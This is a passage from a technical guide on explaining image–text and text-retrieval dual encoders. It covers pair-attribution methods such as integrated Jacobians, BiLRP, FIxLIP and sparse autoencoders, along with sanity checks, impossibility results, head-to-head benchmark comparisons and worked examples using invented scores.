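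*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also shows that single-feature attributions fail even on very simple functions with correlated features, and proves a positive result for groups of features. This is a reason to hide words that nearly always occur together, such as "fire" and "hydrant", as one unit.

Another way to avoid masks is to replace things. Hard negative captions do this for the caption, but changing only one side again mixes the match with main effects. We can change both sides with a photograph of a dog on a beach, an edited copy with a cat in its place, and a caption for each:

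| | "a dog on a beach" | "a cat on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Cat photograph | 0.22 | 0.30 |

With these invented scores, the double difference is 0.31 − 0.22 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.19. All four inputs look natural, and any amount the beach contributes equally to all four scores cancels out.

The same four inputs can test integrated Jacobians. If we use the cat photograph and the cat caption as the references, the matrix must sum to 0.19. When the method attributes to a hidden layer, any part of the 0.19 assigned to features other than the animal and its name shows how far attention has spread the information by that layer.

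### Randomised weights and rotated embeddings

An explanation of a trained model should change when we destroy what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by replacing trained weights with random ones, recomputing the saliency map and comparing it with the original. If the two look alike, the map mostly reflects the picture or the network's architecture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients pass back through ReLUs, among the methods that fail such checks.

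Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that returns noise passes easily because its maps never resemble each other. Binder and colleagues have also criticised the common version of the check, which randomises layers from the top down.

In a dual encoder, we can randomise one tower at a time. If randomising the caption tower hardly changes the image map, the map doesn't show what matched the caption. An easier variant is to substitute an unrelated caption. A raw attention map fails this test because it is the same for every caption.

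Other changes to the model should leave the matrix unchanged. For example, applying the same rotation to both towers' embeddings changes no score, so it should change no cell. Integrated Jacobians pass this test because their cells are dot products of vectors that rotate with the embeddings. BiLRP can fail it if γ is above zero in the last layer, because γ strengthens only positive weights and a rotation changes which weights are positive.

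### Do the impossibility theorems apply to pairs?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result has three conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, so the values for a sum of two functions are the sums of the values for each.
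- The class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

The main theorem concerns values for single features, but the reasoning also applies to pairs. Suppose that each input has one feature, which is 0 in the blank and 1 in the actual input, and each embedding has one coordinate. The second tower's output goes from 0 to 1. In Model A, the first tower's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In Model B, it rises to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.9 and then falls back to 1. Any complete pair attribution must give the single cell a value of 1 in both models. But if we lower the first feature from 1 to 0.9, the score falls to 0.9 in Model A and rises to 1.2 in Model B, so we can't tell from the matrix whether the score will rise or fall.

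The problem extends to more features by linearity, because a tower can be a sum of such functions. Integrated Jacobians have this weakness because they are complete for the four-term difference and linear in each tower. In the example, the matrix correctly gives the effect of complete removal, which lowers the score by 1 in both models. With several features, the matrix can get even this effect wrong. In "not good", the cell for "good" is 0, although deleting the word lowers the score by 1. Moeller and colleagues themselves cite the theorems as a reason for caution about such counterfactual conclusions.

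These are worst cases. The theorems show only that the matrix can't rule out a particular CLIP model behaving like Model B, which doesn't mean that the model behaves that way.

Giving up completeness isn't enough to avoid the problem. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the model's output alone leaves possible. Gradients aren't complete, but they are still uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable with a bounded gradient. They become informative if we also know a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees unless tree depth is limited.

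The proofs are for tabular data, but the remedy Günther and colleagues suggest, supplying information about stability along with the explanation, would also suit dual encoders. Someone publishing an attribution matrix could recompute it for slightly altered photographs and captions and report how much the values change.

Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method, which learns an order of importance by minimising a chosen loss while partly replacing components' activations with those from another input. Adding a constant to all the importance scores leaves the order unchanged, so completeness doesn't constrain the order. They also point out that Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods that optimise the task directly. The reply is convincing for the loss that the method optimises, but the method ranks single components, so it doesn't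 provide a matrix of pairs.

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly, as the double difference does. It measures the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from an attribution, so the theorems don't apply to it. However, it covers only four inputs, so a claim about how CLIP treats dogs in general requires testing many photographs.

### Error terms and controls for sparse autoencoders

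With SAE features and a dot product, subtracting feature i from the query embedding and feature j from the document embedding always gives a double difference of zᵢyⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), which is the cell for that pair. We still need to test whether the cells account for the score and whether the features' labels are accurate.

To cover the whole score, the feature matrix needs extra rows and columns for the error and bias terms. Arora and colleagues similarly give the error term its own attribution score when they attribute a language model's output to SAE features.

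To test a feature's name, we have to edit the text. If we delete the sentence about kidney stones from a passage and encode it again, the activation of "Kidney stones" should drop. The score should also fall by roughly the total of that feature's column, unless the deletion changed other features too, which we can check in the new activations.

When Cai and colleagues erase directions from a document embedding to test Xetrieval, they rescale the result to length one before computing the cosine. This can distort the comparison. For example, a query at (1, 0) and a document at (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Erasing the document's second coordinate, which contributes nothing to the match, leaves (0.6, 0). Rescaling turns that into (1, 0), and the cosine rises to 1.

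Cai and colleagues found that similarity rose when they erased their control features, which are active in the document but not in the query. This geometry alone would produce such a rise, so the contrast with the control is weaker evidence than it appears. Reporting the dot product before rescaling would remove the effect, since in the example that dot product stays at 0.6.

### A test procedure

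1. Write down what a cell is supposed to mean: which score or gap it belongs to, which blank it uses, what its row and column stand for, and how many other features are visible.
2. Compare the matrix's total with the quantity it should add up to, if the method is complete. Then double the integration steps or draw new masks, and ignore cells that change sign.
3. Substitute an unrelated caption, then randomise one tower. If the matrix hardly changes, there is no point in going on.
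4. Choose the cells to test before computing any double differences, for example the ten largest, the ten most negative and twenty at random. Compare the signs first and then the sizes. If hiding single patches has almost no effect, use whole objects and phrases.
5. Repeat the test with a different kind of mask. For the most important pairs, also use natural replacements on both sides.
6. Predict the scores of new masked inputs, and compare the error with that of a formula that has only main effects.
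7. If the explanation concerns a ranking, delete the words that supposedly decided it and check whether the order changes as predicted.
8. For SAE features, add the error and bias terms, edit the texts, and repeat any erasure with equally many of the query's strongest features. Then repeat it with a dictionary whose directions are held near random values.
9. Compare the result with bounding boxes last. If the matrix has passed the earlier tests, a low score at this point probably reflects how the model works.

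## Choosing a method: what head-to-head tests found

Three papers compare pair-attribution methods on the same kinds of image–text model, but their rankings differ. Integrated Jacobians do best on almost every test in the first, do badly on two of three tests in the second, and range from excellent to very poor in the third, depending on the model. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measure, so it helps to know which test is closest to one's own question.

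### Deletion and pointing tests on CLIP

Moeller and colleagues compared integrated Jacobians with three alternatives. Interaction-CAM uses only the gradients at the actual input, and InteractionLIME fits a bilinear formula to masked scores. The third, a similarity map, simply multiplies each patch's final vector by each word's. These are the results for OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-B/16) on COCO:

| | Integrated Jacobians | Interaction-CAM | InteractionLIME | Similarity map | Random order |
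|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting patches (lower is better) | 16.33 | 21.04 | 20.25 | 23.97 | 20.47 |
| Inserting patches (higher is better) | 24.43 | 20.47 | 20.58 | 16.24 | 20.47 |
| Deleting words (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| Inserting words (higher is better) | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pointing accuracy | 79.0% | 54.6% | 34.9% | 21.4% | – |

Integrated Jacobians came first in every row, and on image patches they were the only method clearly better than a random order. They led in pointing accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on all four CLIP models tested, for both COCO and Flickr30k photographs. The COCO pointing test used about 3,500 image–caption pairs. It included only objects that were the single instance of their class in the picture and had a bounding box larger than one patch, so it left out crowded scenes and tiny objects.

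Among the other methods, doing well on one kind of test doesn't mean doing well on the other. Interaction-CAM points to the right object far more often than InteractionLIME does, but InteractionLIME is better in all four deletion and insertion rows. This is probably because pointing accuracy depends only on the patch with the highest attribution for the object's name, so a method can point to the right object even if it ranks the other patches almost at random. Deletion, in contrast, depends on the order of all the patches for the whole caption.

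The similarity map takes almost no computation, but deleting the patches it ranks highest lowers the score more slowly than deleting patches at random. Using vectors from the second-to-last layer raised its pointing accuracy to 38.1%, but its deletion result, 20.91, was still no better than random.

InteractionLIME's one success was on captions, with a CLIP model trained on LAION and fine-tuned on COCO. It scored 4.05 against integrated Jacobians' 4.32 for deleting words (lower is better) and 9.89 against 9.26 for inserting them (higher is better). Integrated Jacobians were still far ahead on image patches, with 65.94 against 83.43 for deletion.

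### Recognition tests with several objects

FIxLIP, which fits main effects and pairs to masked scores, was not part of that comparison. Baniecki and colleagues compared it with integrated Jacobians (which they call exCLIP) in 2025, using their recognition test with a grid of four photographs. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli repeated the test in 2026 with mostly different objects and added meta-attribution, which divides a saliency map's values among the caption's words. Both papers used 500 inputs for each number of named objects. With four objects, the scores were:

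| | CLIP ViT-B/32 (2025) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (2026) | MetaCLIP-2 (2026) | SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32 (2026) | SigLIP-2 ViT-L/16 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| FIxLIP | 0.81–0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Meta-attribution, generic attention | – | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Meta-attribution, MaskCLIP | – | 0.89 | – | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Meta-attribution, Grad-ECLIP | – | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
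| Grad-ECLIP alone | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On CLIP and MetaCLIP-2, integrated Jacobians beat FIxLIP, and meta-attribution of the generic attention map does as well or better. The CLIP numbers seem fairly reliable because Baniecki and colleagues had already reported 0.87 for integrated Jacobians and 0.77 to 0.81 for the versions of FIxLIP on ViT-B/16. These are close to the 2026 figures, even though the objects were different.

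FIxLIP may score lower here because of noise. It estimates thousands of cells from random masks, so its estimates contain some noise, and the recognition score counts every cell, however small. If 70% of a matrix's absolute value is correct and the other 30% is noise with random signs, half of the noise counts as correct by chance and the matrix scores 0.85.

Integrated Jacobians score surprisingly low on SigLIP-2, at about half their CLIP score. That could even be chance level, since a shuffled matrix would score 0.46 if negative cells made up 42% of its absolute value, but the 2026 tables don't report that share. The cause of the drop is unclear, though it may be SigLIP-2's different way of pooling patches, or blank inputs that suit it less well than they suit CLIP. A good record on CLIP is therefore not enough to trust integrated Jacobians on another family of models.

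Pair methods also lose their advantage when the caption names only one object. On CLIP ViT-B/16, the plain attention map scored 0.77, FIxLIP 0.76 and integrated Jacobians 0.71. On MetaCLIP-2, they scored 0.84, 0.70 and 0.83 respectively. An attention map, which takes a fraction of a second to compute, may therefore be enough for a prompt with a single noun.

These results are little evidence of how well the methods handle harder language. The test's captions name a few objects from a short list, so a method could score well and still be wrong about words like "red", "behind" or "not".

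### Why FIxLIP wins when features are masked

The methods rank in the opposite order in the 2025 paper's other two tests. In an insertion and deletion test on 1,000 COCO pairs with CLIP ViT-B/32, Baniecki and colleagues compared how well each explanation finds sets of features with high and low scores. FIxLIP did best, while integrated Jacobians and Grad-ECLIP ranked the sets poorly. FIxLIP also predicted the order of masked scores better than the rival methods, whose rank correlation was only about 0.5.

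Baniecki and colleagues attribute the first of these failures to the main effects and within-input interactions that integrated Jacobians leave out. A small invented example shows how much these can matter. The first row and column below give what each feature adds to the score alone, and the inner cells give the cross-input interactions:

| | Alone | With "dog" | With "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 0 | 0.03 |
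| Dog patch | 0 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Ball patch | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

A method that reports the four inner cells exactly gets a perfect recognition score, because both matches are positive and both mismatches are negative. But when it is used to find the two features that together give the highest score, it picks the dog patch and "dog", which add 0.04. The right answer is the ball patch and "ball", which add 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.08. The method misses this pair because most of the 0.08 comes from main effects, which the inner cells leave out.

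Within-input interactions cause a similar problem. If either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise the dog, revealing the second adds little. A cross-input matrix still adds up both patches' cells, so the sets it scores highest contain many redundant patches of the dog. FIxLIP can correct for this by giving the pair of patches a negative value.

A second reason for the reversal is that FIxLIP chooses its coefficients to minimise the error on masked scores, and the test measures how well it predicts masked scores. The test masks are new, but they come from the same distribution as the masks used for fitting. For each of the three values of p in Baniecki and colleagues' tests, the version of FIxLIP fitted with that p beat the rival methods on masks drawn with the same p. The tests also hide features the way FIxLIP does, whereas integrated Jacobians use different blanks by default.

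The published scores don't separate these two causes. Giving both methods the same main effects and within-input terms would do so.

The choice of data may matter too. The 1,000 COCO pairs were the ones the model scored highest. Such a sample contains few of the model's mistakes, which are often what people want explained.

Each paper's method does well on the tests its authors chose. Integrated Jacobians do best on nearly every test in the paper by Moeller and colleagues, FIxLIP does best on two of the three tests in the 2025 paper, and meta-attribution generally leads on recognition, the one benchmark the 2026 paper reports for image–text models. This needn't involve bad faith, since researchers who think a good explanation predicts masked scores will build a method that does so and a test that checks it. Somewhat reassuringly, both later papers also report results unfavorable to FIxLIP,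 their lead author's own method.

### Text retrieval and sparse autoencoders

None of the three comparisons covers text retrieval, and none tests relevance propagation or sparse autoencoders on a dual encoder. The closest evidence for text comes from Vasileiou and Eberle, who found that BiLRP recovered noun matches between sentences better than token embeddings or uncorrected gradients did. They did not test integrated Jacobians or a masking method, and two short sentences are an easier case than a query and a long passage.

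The SAE studies discussed earlier mostly compare their features with other dictionaries or with raw coordinates. Comparing an SAE with a token-pair matrix would require a quantity that both can predict, such as how much the gap between two passages' scores changes after a sentence is deleted. The matrix would predict this from the sentence's cells, and the SAE from the activations the sentence caused. None of the papers here reports such a comparison, so the choice of method for a query and a passage has to rest on access, compute and checks on the retriever itself.

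### From question to method

The choice depends first on what access you have to the model. Gradients, relevance propagation and saliency maps need its weights. An SAE needs only embeddings, and so does the fast version of FIxLIP, which combines separately encoded inputs. If a web service returns only scores, ProxySHAP is the natural choice. Thies and colleagues explained a SigLIP-2 score using 2,048 model calls.

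A method can also need too much memory. On GPUs with 40 GB of memory, Baniecki and colleagues could not run the published code for integrated Jacobians on CLIP ViT-B/16 with captions longer than 24 tokens. This may be a limit of the code more than of the method, since summing within each patch before combining the towers avoids the largest table.

| Question | Method | Access | Cost | Cells sum to | Test |
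|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patches raised the score for this caption? | Saliency map, such as Grad-ECLIP | Weights | About 0.02 seconds | No fixed total | Deletion against a random order |
| Which word of a short caption matches which region? | Meta-attribution | Weights | 256 maps for eight words | The map's value for each patch | Double differences for phrases and regions |
| Which features of the two inputs match? | Integrated Jacobians | Weights | 2–10 minutes for CLIP | The four-term difference | Double differences, with more steps as a check |
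| Which words of two texts match, at lower cost? | BiLRP | Weights | About 2 minutes | The score, apart from bias effects | Double differences for words |
| What happens when parts are hidden? | FIxLIP | Embeddings | 3,072 encodings or more | No exact total | Error on new masks against main effects only |
| The same, with access only to scores | ProxySHAP | Scores | 2,048 calls or more | No exact total for Banzhaf interactions | Error on new masks |
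| Which query words put one passage first? | Shapley values of the gap | Embeddings | Eight encodings for three words | The gap, minus the gap for a blank query | Delete the deciding word |
| Which concepts link a query and a passage? | SAE | Embeddings | Fast, once trained | The score, with bias and error terms | Edit the text and erase features |
| Does this word depend on this region? | Double difference | Embeddings or scores | Four encodings | Not applicable | Repeat with another mask |

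### A query and two passages

Suppose a search engineer wants to know why Passage 1 came above Passage 2 for "cheap flights Oslo", with a gap of 0.02. The question is about the gap, and the query has only three words, so there is no need for gradients or sampling. The engineer can encode all eight versions of the query and compare each with the two stored passage embeddings. With invented numbers:

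| Visible query words | Passage 1 minus Passage 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| cheap | −0.10 |
| flights | 0 |
| Oslo | 0.12 |
| cheap, flights | −0.14 |
| cheap, Oslo | 0.02 |
| flights, Oslo | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.02 |

The Shapley values are −0.12 for "cheap", 0 for "flights" and 0.14 for "Oslo", which add up to 0.02. The table also contains the results of the deletion test. Passage 2 leads by 0.14 without "Oslo", and the gap stays at 0.02 without "flights". The table shows that "flights" increases both the lead that "Oslo" gives Passage 1 and the lead that "cheap" gives Passage 2, and that these two effects cancel.

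To find what "Oslo" matched, the engineer can hide one sentence of Passage 1 at a time and compute that sentence's double difference with "Oslo". Ten sentences take ten more encodings. The engineer needs to do the same for Passage 2, because a poor match there also helps Passage 1.

A token-pair method is worth running only if the engineer needs attributions for individual words inside a sentence. BiLRP is enough for a quick look, but integrated Jacobians are safer if the sentence contains a phrase like "not in Oslo", because BiLRP can miss the effect of "not". An SAE could help if the passage refers to Norway's capital without naming Oslo, as long as the SAE's error terms are well below the gap of 0.02.

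### A photograph and a caption

Suppose someone wants to know whether CLIP ViT-B/16 connects "red" with the ball in "a black dog chasing a red ball". The caption has seven words, so meta-attribution needs 128 maps. The recognition results favour the generic attention map for this model, and integrated Jacobians are a reasonable way to check the result. For SigLIP-2, I would start with meta-attribution of MaskCLIP or with FIxLIP.

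But those results concern nouns, and "red" is an adjective, so the matrix needs a direct check. Three versions of the photograph and two of the caption are enough (the scores are again invented):

| | Full caption | Without "red" | Effect of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.310 | 0.290 | 0.020 |
| Ball hidden | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Dog hidden | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.020 |

Hiding the ball removes three quarters of the effect of "red" (a double difference of 0.015), and hiding the dog removes none of it (a double difference of 0), so the model connects "red" with the ball. If the largest cells for "red" in the matrix had been on the dog, these five encodings would be a good reason to distrust the matrix.

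For a long caption, phrases are often better units of explanation than single words. In one of Rymarski and colleagues' medical examples, an explanation by single words did not distinguish between the two kidneys, while one that treated "the right kidney" as a unit highlighted the correct one. FIxLIP is the better choice for finding out what the model would do if part of the picture were covered, even though it scores lower at matching words to objects.
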